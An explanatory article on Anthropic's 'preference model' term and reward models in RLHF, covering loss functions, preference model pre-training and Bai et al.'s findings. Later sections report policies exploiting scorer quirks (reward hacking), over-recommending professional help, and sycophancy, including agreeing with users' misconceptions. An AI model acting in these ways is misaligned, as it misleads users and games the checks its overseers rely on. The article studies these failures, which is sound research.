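# Anthropic's term "preference model" (PM) and the reward model in RLHF

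## What a preference model is and what it does in RLHF

A preference model (PM) is a language model retrained to read a prompt and a response and output one number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. The AI company Anthropic used this name in papers from 2021 and 2022 for what most other researchers call a reward model. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training chatbots and other text-generating systems on human judgements of their output.

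The two terms overlap, and Anthropic has used "preference models" for the same networks that OpenAI called "reward models". In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained reward models with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). A month later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) noted, as one difference from their own work, that OpenAI's team "did not train preference models larger than 6B parameters". Hugging Face's explainer *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, published that December, gives "preference model" as a second name for the reward model and uses the two interchangeably. Both names remain in use, and *WorldPM* (2025) treats "preference modeling" as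 a synonym for reward modeling.

### How RLHF runs

Pretraining adjusts a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any prompt, but the training objective has little to do with quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym.

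In reinforcement learning, a system called the policy produces an output and receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A summary or a piece of advice doesn't come with a score, so RLHF provides a way to create one.

Stiennon and colleagues, whose policy wrote short summaries of Reddit posts, went through these steps:

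1. They sampled summaries of a post from the policy and from other sources, and showed them in pairs to paid labelers, who picked the better of the two. One post, two summaries and a pick make up one comparison. The dataset they released holds 64,832 of them.
2. They trained another language model, the reward model, to predict the labelers' picks.
3. They let the policy write new summaries. The reward model scored each one, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the policy towards higher scores. No person took part in this step.

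The cycle can then repeat, with new comparisons of the improved policy's output. In 2020, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, to the references 43% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to general instructions. To reduce labeling work, they asked each labeler to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

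The reward in the last step is usually the score with something taken off:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives that response, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the policy before reinforcement learning, and β sets the size of the deduction. A policy that drifts far from its starting point loses reward. Stiennon and colleagues wanted this penalty partly because the reward model had learned from a certain range of summaries and might score others inaccurately. According to Hugging Face, the policy can end up writing gibberish that scores well without the penalty. Anthropic's version has the same form, with a very small penalty.

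### Why a model does the judging

A reward model spares people from having to judge every response as the policy writes it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots. They ruled out having people supply all the reward because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and somebody would have to watch all of it. Instead, they asked for judgements on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, fitted a reward function to those judgements, and used it to score the rest. Their contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

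Having people judge every response is impractical for language models too. Bai and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 written by a language model. Reading one response to each prompt, at a minute per response, would take more than 8,400 hours. The policy also keeps changing during training, so the judgements have to arrive continually and fast.

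A hand-written formula can also score outputs quickly. Summarization researchers already used one called ROUGE, which applies simple rules to compare a summary with a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model predicted human preferences better than ROUGE did, and that people preferred summaries from a policy trained on the reward model to those from one trained on ROUGE.

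People are asked to compare responses rather than score them, even though the aim is a number. Hugging Face explains that people use scales differently, which makes their scores noisy and hard to pool. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning their preferences.

Training the reward model separately from the policy also lets researchers test it by itself, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the unseen group's choices, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices had been in the training data. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models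 predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would.

A preference model with that level of agreement can still score responses oddly, because it learns whatever regularities the comparisons contain. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post about a 7-billion-parameter preference model trained on Anthropic's public data, web addresses lowered the score and a gratuitous "Thank you. No problem!" raised it. A reader counted 940 comparisons in the training data in which "https://" appeared only in the rejected response, and 199 in which it appeared only in the preferred one. The poster considered this model poor and expected a stronger one to be less crude.

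### A language model with a single output

At each token of its input, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that encodes what it has processed so far. Its last layer converts the hidden state into one number for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and these numbers give the probabilities for the next token. To make a preference model, researchers replace this last layer with a much smaller one, called a "head", that outputs a single weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.

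Anthropic's models read that output at the final token. The position matters, since a model that processes text from left to right has the whole prompt and response behind it only when it reaches the end. So a prompt and one response go in, and one number, r, comes out. (Some later systems read two responses together, which makes them a different kind of object.)

Stiennon and colleagues initialized the head with random weights, so its first scores were meaningless. The rest of the network came from a model that could already summarize. Starting from a trained language model means the preference model does not have to learn English from a few tens of thousands of comparisons. The preference model can also differ in size from the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models for policies of up to 175 billion parameters, because this saved computation and because training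 reward models at the larger size could be unstable.

### From two scores to a probability

Labelers supply picks, while the network outputs scores, and training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that item A beats item B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as p = exp(r), where r can be any number, turns this into

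P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings estimates who will win.

Training then looks for scores that make the labelers' actual picks probable. For each comparison it computes a loss, a number that gets smaller as the prediction gets better, by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual pick. In the notation of Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, where "good" is the response that won and "bad" the one that lost,

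loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

OpenAI's papers write the same quantity as −log σ(r_good − r_bad), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives both forms and shows that they are equal.

Suppose a preference model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B. The table shows this case and a few others.

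| Score of A | Score of B | Chance that A is preferred | Loss if the judge picked A | Loss if the judge picked B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 11.2 | 10.2 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |

After each batch of comparisons, the training algorithm raises the winners' scores and lowers the losers'. The strength of each adjustment is 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. In the example, a choice of A widens the gap between the scores with a strength of 0.27, and a choice of B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. If 100 judges saw this pair and 73 chose A, the adjustments would balance at a gap of about 1, which is the current gap. A well-fitted gap is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that a judge chooses A over B, here 73 to 27.

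The last row of the table adds 10 to both scores, and the result doesn't change because the 10 cancels in the subtraction. A score therefore has no meaning alone. In the forum post on interpreting preference models, for example, the response "I don't know" received −7.19, which is meaningful only in comparison with the higher scores of other responses to the same prompt. Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so the loss would stay the same if every response to a question about cooking gained 10 points and the scores for a question about tax didn't change.

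Researchers who want the scores to have a fixed zero point have to choose one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with responses their labelers had written.

Bradley–Terry is an assumption about how people choose, and Lambert calls it only a useful approximation. One flaw is that the predicted probability of a judge choosing the higher-scored option approaches 100% as the gap in scores widens, whereas real judges sometimes misclick or lose concentration even when one option is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

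### The data, the scorer and the reward

The names "preference model" and "reward model" both tend to blur the distinction between the training data, the trained network, and the network's use. The network is trained on comparisons between responses. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, which can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. "Preference model" describes the network by its data and "reward model" describes it by its use, so two labs could use different names for the same network and both be right.

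A preference model can also filter responses. Askell and colleagues mention this use, and Bai and colleagues put it into practice. They had a language model write several responses, usually 16, and used the preference model's scores to choose which to keep. This filtering needs no reinforcement learning, so the scores don't serve as rewards.

Rewards can come from scorers that were not trained on preferences. Lambert describes one kind, outcome reward models. These are trained on labels that mark a solution to a problem as correct or incorrect, so "preference model" would be an odd name for them. The Interconnects newsletter post *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* likewise links a shift in vocabulary from "preference models" towards "reward models" to the new signals developers can collect from users of a released chatbot.

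Some researchers instead use "preference model" to mean the equation. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses the term for the rule that gives the probability that a judge prefers one stretch of behaviour to another. In this usage, the Bradley–Terry formula is itself a preference model, and the scores that go into it are rewards.

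## Askell et al. 2021 and the origin of the name

In their 2021 paper, Askell and colleagues studied preference models without training any policy by reinforcement learning. They measured how well language models of different sizes could learn to tell better text from worse, and whether large public datasets could make that learning more efficient. They mostly tested a preference model by giving it pairs of texts and counting how often it scored the better one higher.

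Askell et al. had reinforcement learning in mind. They reasoned that a model that struggles to recognize good outcomes will also struggle to produce them, so a preference model's accuracy should give some idea of how well a policy trained on its scores would do.

### Preference models against imitation

The authors pretrained seven language models, the smallest with 13 million parameters and the largest with 52 billion, on 400 billion tokens each. They then compared three kinds of further training:

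- In imitation learning, the model sees only the good response from each pair and learns to make it more probable.
- In binary discrimination, the model learns to separate correct examples from incorrect ones, such as code that passes its tests from code that fails.
- In ranked preference modeling, the model learns to score examples whose quality varies by degrees, such as summaries of the same article.

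Binary discrimination and ranked preference modeling used the same network design and the comparison loss from the previous section, and differed only in their data. To fit a true-or-false question into that loss, Askell et al. paired the question followed by the right label with the question followed by the wrong label, and marked the first as preferred.

A model trained by imitation has no output head for scoring responses, so Askell et al. (2021) averaged the probability it gave to each response over the tokens and treated the response with the higher average as the model's choice.

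Askell et al. classed three tasks as ranked: picking the better of two summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' data, picking the most sensible continuation of a described event, and judging which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it. They classed six as binary: four sets of ethics questions, one task that asked for the last word of a passage, and one that used Python code. For the code task, they collected about 500,000 functions from public repositories, had their models rewrite each function from its description, and ran the existing tests on the results. The preference model then had to pick a working program from up to 100 attempts.

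On the ranked tasks, preference models were much more accurate than imitation, and their lead tended to grow with model size. On the binary tasks, the two methods performed about equally. Askell et al. find this fairly intuitive. With ranked data, imitation can either use only the very best examples, which leaves little to train on, or use everything and learn to reproduce mediocre work. This is less of a problem with a collection of correct programs, since all of them are equally correct.

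The result for binary tasks may depend on how strong the imitation model already is. In the same year, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI found that, on mathematics problems, a model trained to recognize correct solutions gained more from extra data than imitation did. Askell and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Cobbe's team had only thousands of problems, while their own models had already trained on millions of Python files. The line between the categories is also partly a matter of convention. They point out that passing a test is binary, but code quality looks more like a continuum.

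The code task also exposed a weakness. In some of the experiments, having more attempts to choose from made the chosen program less likely to work. That could not happen with a perfect scorer, so the preference model must have given its highest scores to some broken programs. Askell et al. call this a robustness failure. A reinforcement learning policy also searches for high scores, and can run into the same kind of error.

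### Preference model pre-training

Good comparisons are expensive to collect. When contractors compared Askell et al.'s chatbots, they barely distinguished the 13-billion-parameter model from the 52-billion-parameter one. Askell et al. attributed this to the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. More careful labeling would probably mean smaller datasets. Preference model pre-training (PMP) adds a training stage that makes up for the shortage with judgements that people have already left on public websites.

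| Source | Which text counts as better | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Of two answers to a question, the one with the higher score (based on upvotes, plus a point if the asker accepted it) | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | Of two comments on a post, the one with more upvotes | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | The passage after an editor has undone suspected vandalism | 1.4 million |

The full procedure has five steps:

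1. Pretrain a language model on general text.
2. Collect ranked pairs from the websites, in which text A is better than text B.
3. Convert each ranked pair into two good/bad pairs. In one, A with the label "GOOD" beats A with the label "BAD". In the other, B with the label "BAD" beats B with the label "GOOD".
4. Train the preference model on these pairs.
5. Train it again on the comparisons that actually matter, typically a few thousand to tens of thousands of them.

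The conversion in step 3 changes what the network has to learn. Writing r for the score, the loss on the original pair is

log(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

and the losses on the two converted pairs are

log(1 + exp(r(BAD:A) − r(GOOD:A))) and log(1 + exp(r(GOOD:B) − r(BAD:B)))

Training on the original pair pushes A above B on a single scale. After the conversion, the loss compares two copies of the same text with different labels, and never A with B, so the network learns which label fits each text.

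The conversion raised accuracy on the target tasks by an average of about 5 percentage points when the last step used 500 pairs, and by about 2 points when it used 5,000. This surprised some of the authors, because a preference model is supposed to learn a ranking and the conversion removes the ranking from the data. Their explanation is that a ranking learned from one source can interfere with later training. Reddit voters and people judging summaries may order texts quite differently, and the model would have to unlearn the first ordering before learning the second.

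Askell et al. tested this idea on an artificial problem. They put 676 two-letter symbols in a random order and made four shuffled copies of that order, using 10, 40, 160 and 640 random swaps. They pretrained one model on each shuffled copy and another on a split that labeled the first half of the original order good and the second half bad. Then they trained every model on the original order. Models pretrained on more heavily shuffled copies needed more data, and with enough shuffling, pretraining was worse than no pretraining. The good/bad split did about as well as a moderately shuffled copy. So a ranked dataset would be the better choice if it closely matched the target, but the good/bad version is safer when nobody knows how close the match is.

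With 500 target pairs, PMP clearly helped models above roughly 1 billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. Models pretrained on the comparison loss alone did better at first but then fell behind models that had skipped PMP, perhaps because they had learned to rely on trivial features such as length. Gains were consistent only when the models were also trained to predict the better text token by token.

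### Why Anthropic wrote "preference model"

Anthropic's researchers do not appear to have explained the name in print. Askell and colleagues give no reason for it, and Bai and colleagues use the term in their introduction without comment. Any explanation of the choice therefore has to be inferred from how they used the term.

The name "preference model" suits the 2021 experiments, in which "ranked preference modeling" was one of three training objectives, alongside imitation learning and binary discrimination. "Reward model" would have been a strange name because the study used no rewards. Askell and colleagues remark in a footnote that the scores "could then be used as reward signals for reinforcement learning". They also mention filtering, and proposals for more advanced AI in which models train or evaluate one another. Near the end, they describe preference models being "re-purposed as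 reward models for RL training", which treats supplying rewards as one possible use of an existing preference model.

Askell et al. did not stick to that distinction. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the same networks serving "as preference models for reinforcement learning from human feedback", so they kept the name even when the scores were to become rewards. Bai and colleagues then trained policies on the scores and still wrote "PM", which suggests that Anthropic did not mean to reserve "reward model" for a scorer used in reinforcement learning.

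Other evidence also counts against a deep distinction between preference models and reward models. Askell and colleagues write the score as r, the usual letter for reward, and credit their loss to Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on both papers. Amodei also co-wrote the 2020 summarization paper by Stiennon and colleagues, which calls its scorer a reward model, so the group knew the older term. They nevertheless described the summarization work as a case of preference modeling, and Bai and colleagues applied Anthropic's term to OpenAI's networks.

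Anthropic's researchers were still treating "preference model" and "reward model" as equivalent names in 2023. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) define a preference model as the model that scores responses in RLHF. They write that preference models "can be overoptimized", meaning that a policy can be trained to score highly while the real quality of its responses suffers, and they cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The citation makes sense only if a finding about reward models also applies to preference models.

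The most likely explanation is that the name came from the training task in the 2021 paper and Anthropic kept it when that task became one stage of RLHF.

### Lambert's case for "reward model"

Outside Anthropic, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) use the term "reward models of preference", or "reward models" for short, in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They chose it because the networks serve as a target for optimization and do not accurately represent human values.

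In a 2023 post for the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argued more bluntly that the phrase "preference model" wrongly suggests that the system has captured people's values completely and consistently, at least in outline. In Lambert's view, a true preference model would represent an individual user, perhaps by letting users define what they want, whereas a reward model scores how good an outcome is for the whole system of chatbot and user. Lambert thought that once chatbots also learn from their users' behaviour, such as closing a tab halfway through a response, calling the scorer a preference model would be like calling TikTok's video recommendation system one.

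The TikTok comparison doesn't fit Anthropic's early models very well, because they learned largely from people choosing between two responses, and "preference" is an ordinary word for such a choice. The objection about completeness is harder to dismiss. Those models were trained on the pooled choices of many crowdworkers, and a network trained this way can learn scoring patterns that few people would endorse, such as the higher scores for a gratuitous "Thank you. No problem!" described in the previous section.

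The term "reward" also has problems. Another Interconnects post, which uses "preference model" freely, distinguishes three things that a system might optimize. An engineer writes down a cost function, such as the distance to a target. An environment or game returns a reward. A preference function is an approximation fitted to data on people's past choices. Costs and rewards are normally fixed, so the same action in the same situation gets the same number, but people's preferences change over time and depend on things that aren't in the text on the screen.

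The post also describes an older use of "reward model" in reinforcement learning, where the term meant a network that predicts the reward an environment would give. Researchers could check that network's predictions against the real reward, whereas in RLHF they can only check them against more human judgements.

By 2026 Lambert had condensed the warning into a slogan. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, puts it as "Costs ≠ rewards ≠ preferences". The argument turns on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It applies to a person whose preferences satisfy four conditions:

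- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles does not change which one the person prefers.

A single utility function can then represent that person's preferences, and choosing rationally means maximizing its expected value. According to Lambert, RLHF relies on this result to justify fitting a single score to human choices, even though essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. Labelers change their minds, respond to how a question is framed, and sometimes have circular preferences. They also care about several qualities at once, which the score combines into one number.

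Lambert nevertheless uses "reward model" throughout the lecture. The practical reason, given in Lambert's textbook, is that the network takes the place of the environment that returns rewards in standard reinforcement learning. "Reward model" describes that role without implying that the network's output measures what anyone wants. This argument is about what a name leads readers to believe, and it gives no reason to think that OpenAI's reward models and Anthropic's preference models were different kinds of network.

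### How later writers use the two names

Outside Anthropic, writers often use both names in the same text. The LessWrong forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* calls the network a "PM" and its output "reward". In the comments, one reader asks about "the reward model for ChatGPT" and the reply refers to "a ChatGPT preference model", but neither person appears to see a difference. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) uses "preference model" in its title and "reward model" in its opening pages. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) uses each lab's own term, with "reward model" for the network in OpenAI's method and "PM" for the one in Anthropic's.

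Researchers have also continued to use "preference model" for the rule that turns scores into choices, which can conflict with Anthropic's usage. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to get people to choose more in line with the rule a training method assumes. The paper lists Bai and colleagues among those who "explicitly learn a reward function". So in its terms, Anthropic's PM is a learned reward function, and the preference model is the assumption behind its training.

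Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They call the network that scores responses a "reward model" and the Bradley-Terry formula a "preference model", though their heading "Scalar Preference Reward Model in RLHF" combines the two terms.

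## Bai et al. 2022 and the meaning of the PM score

In their 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues first used PM scores to predict which response a person would pick, which they could check against people's actual choices. They then used the same scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The paper contains evidence that a score can predict these choices well and still make a poor reward.

### The HH-RLHF comparisons

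The paper's dataset is known as HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless"). Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. In helpfulness conversations, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. In harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which counted as the worse one in training.

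| Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A language model before reinforcement learning | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same kind of model, with an early PM choosing the best of several responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies from reinforcement learning, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Bai and colleagues let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told workers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to check facts, and noticed that workers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. (The forum reader's count described earlier, in which web addresses appeared far more often in rejected responses, suggests that this was not the general pattern.)

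PMs trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind, because a refusal is usually harmless and rarely helpful. PMs trained on a mixture could learn both, and larger PMs were more robust to an uneven mixture.

### Converting a score into Elo points

To compare whole chatbots, the researchers had crowdworkers talk to two models at once, counted how often each model's response won, and fitted Elo ratings to the counts. On the Elo scale, the chance that A beats B is

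P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

where E_A and E_B are the ratings. The Bradley–Terry formula for PM scores has the same shape, but with exp(r_B − r_A) in place of the power of 10. The two formulas give the same probability when

r_A − r_B = (ln 10 / 400) · (E_A − E_B)

Since ln 10 is about 2.303, a difference of 1 in PM score equals 400 / 2.303, or about 174 Elo points.

| Difference in PM score | Difference in Elo | Predicted win rate of the higher-scored response |
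|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87 | 62% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% |
| 4 | 695 | 98% |

The paper prints the Elo formula without a minus sign, as 1 / (1 + 10^(Δ/400)), where Δ is the difference in Elo. If Δ is a model's own rating minus its opponent's, a lead of 174 points would give a win rate of 27%. The formula works only if Δ is the opponent's rating minus the model's own. The paper's later formula for PM scores has the correct signs.

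Bai and colleagues call win rates, Elo scores and PM scores conceptually interchangeable. They use different units for Elo and PM scores so that readers can distinguish crowdworkers' actual choices (Elo) from a model's predictions of those choices (PM scores).

### How good the predictions were

A predictor is well calibrated if events it gives a 73% chance happen about 73% of the time. The researchers sorted held-out comparisons by the gap between the two scores and checked how often raters had preferred the higher-scored response. PMs trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. PMs trained on the helpful-and-harmless mixture were slightly underconfident, meaning raters preferred the higher-scored response a little more often than the scores implied.

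Calibration is evidence that the scores match the crowdworkers' choices, but not that those choices were good. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor compared with similar projects. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest PM agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although the researchers suspected the sample was unrepresentative.

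As a more independent test, Bai et al. used the HHH evaluation, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic had written for its 2021 paper. The PM chose the better response 86% of the time. A Google team had reported a mean human score of 75% on the same set.

The PM's few confident mistakes all involved honesty. In the worst one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better response admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search. The PM strongly favoured the other response, which claims to have done that search, then fluently but wrongly explains that the Electoral College has 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 votes to win. (There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes.)

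Bai and colleagues suggest that the PM failed because people had written these responses, whereas its training data contained only responses from models. That may be part of the reason, but a crowdworker who doesn't check facts could easily make the same choice, in which case the score would correctly predict the crowdworker's bad judgement.

### "No good reason" to use the score as the reward

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used

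r_total = r_PM − 0.001 × KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm in the penalty formula given earlier. KL typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 and the reward was almost equal to the PM score. A difference of 0.1 in PM score corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 52.5%, and the researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

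Bai et al. then remark that there is "no good reason" to use the score directly as the reward. They did it because it was simple and because earlier work, such as the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, had done the same. In a footnote they suggest that it may be better to penalize bad behaviour more strongly, to improve the policy's worst responses. At the end of the paper they return to the idea and propose using some other function of the score.

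This remark distinguishes the PM score from the reward more clearly than anything else in Anthropic's early papers. Because the PM is trained on comparisons, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person picks one response over the other. This training doesn't determine how much a policy should value an extra point. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, so that value has to be specified, and using the raw score as the reward assumes that every point is worth the same.

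Suppose one policy's responses always score 1 point above a reference response. Another policy's responses score 5 points above it half the time and 2 points below it the other half.

| Policy | Average score above the reference | Average chance of beating the reference | Average logarithm of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always +1 | 1.0 | 73% | −0.31 |
| Erratic: +5 or −2 | 1.5 | 56% | −1.07 |

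The erratic policy is better if the reward is the raw score, but the steady policy is better with either of the other two rewards. The PM and its predictions are the same in all three cases.

Later researchers tried both alternatives. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed the logarithm in the last column, with a fairly good response as the reference. This reward rises almost one-for-one with the score below the reference and flattens above it, so the policy gains most by improving its poor responses, much as Bai and colleagues had suggested.

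Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two responses that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, a difference a person might hardly notice. With the raw score and a penalty weight of 1, the ideal policy makes the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's about 10 times larger than before training, compared with 1.01 times for the transformed score. They write that Bradley–Terry rewards "don't automatically correspond to utilities". When they trained policies on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the transformed score produced larger improvements for the same amount of drift from the starting policy.

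A transformation like this needs a reference response because PM scores have no fixed zero point. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of PM scores for the starting policy's responses to each prompt.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the predicted chance of beating a reference response as the reward, as in the table's third column. This reward cannot exceed 1, however high the raw score. They compared it with the raw score on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, using four base models and another language model as the judge. With the raw score, the smallest model's scores kept rising after about 10,000 steps while its win rate fell. Two larger models collapsed, but the fourth, Qwen3-4B, improved steadily with either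 reward. The bounded reward did little to raise the best win rate reached during training, but it kept all four models stable, which was its main benefit.

### What optimization does to the score

A PM is calibrated on responses like those in its training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, including those whose scores are mistakenly high. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate PM on each half. They trained policies on the scores of one PM (the "train PM") and used the other (the "test PM") only to measure progress.

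The train PM and the test PM gave the policy very similar scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the train PM's scores were higher, because the policy had begun to exploit that PM's quirks. Larger PMs were less prone to this than smaller ones. The experiment probably understates the problem, because both PMs were trained on preferences from the same crowdworkers and may share mistakes. If both overrate confident wrong answers, for instance, their scores can rise together while the policy gets worse.

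Asking people is a stricter test. When crowdworkers compared policies from different points in training, the policies improved, but by much less than the PM scores had predicted. The researchers give three reasons:

- The PM had scored single responses added to existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. This difference explained a significant part of the gap.
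- Score differences may not add up. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2 points, A's real advantage over C is probably less than 4.
- The PM may have overrated the policy's responses.

A policy can also over-optimize one part of the score. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores could still have increased. The researchers attributed this to their data collection. Workers in harmlessness conversations picked the worse response, so the comparisons gave the PM examples of what to avoid but few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

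Bai et al.'s more general remedy was to keep collecting comparisons of the latest policies' responses and retraining the PM on them, which they called iterated online RLHF. The final PM's accuracy was 74% on comparisons of responses from the original language model, 70% on those where an early PM had picked the responses, and 67% on those from the reinforcement learning policies. Accuracy fell because better responses are harder to tell apart, and their scores lie closer together. The drop does not mean that the PM was getting worse, since the same PM produced all three figures.

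The new data still helped. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained one PM on about 44,000 of the original comparisons and another on the same number of comparisons drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the second PM's scores.

### Sycophancy and the Claude 2 preference model

New comparisons cannot correct a mistake that the people making them share. Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, which may result from such a mistake. A sycophantic model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's false belief.

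Sharma et al. (2023) first looked for signs of sycophancy in the HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in 15,000 helpfulness comparisons on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter PM. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Being more truthful also made a response more likely to be chosen.

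They then tested the PM that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. This PM had learned helpfulness from human judgements, including some of the HH-RLHF data, and harmlessness from AI judgements. The test used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The PM then scores a sycophantic response that agrees, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation.

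The sycophantic response outscored the bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with explanations usually outscored the sycophantic response, but on the hardest of eight difficulty levels they lost to it 45% of the time. To make the test difficult, the researchers had generated 4,096 sycophantic responses for each misconception and used another PM to pick the most convincing. Bare corrections give the user very little information, so the 95% figure probably reflects a preference for detail as well as for agreement. The 45% figure is better evidence of a problem with truthfulness, because both responses gave reasons.

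Crowdworkers judging the same kind of pairs without internet access showed a similar weakness. They tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Collecting more judgements under these conditions might therefore not fix the PM.

A PM that sometimes gives sycophantic responses high scores does not always make a chatbot more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling, which keeps whichever of N responses the PM scores highest. As N rose to 32, two kinds of sycophancy fell: changing an answer to suit the user's stated belief, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeating the user's mistakes became more common, as did tailoring feedback to whether the user liked a piece of writing. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the PM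 cannot have been its only source.

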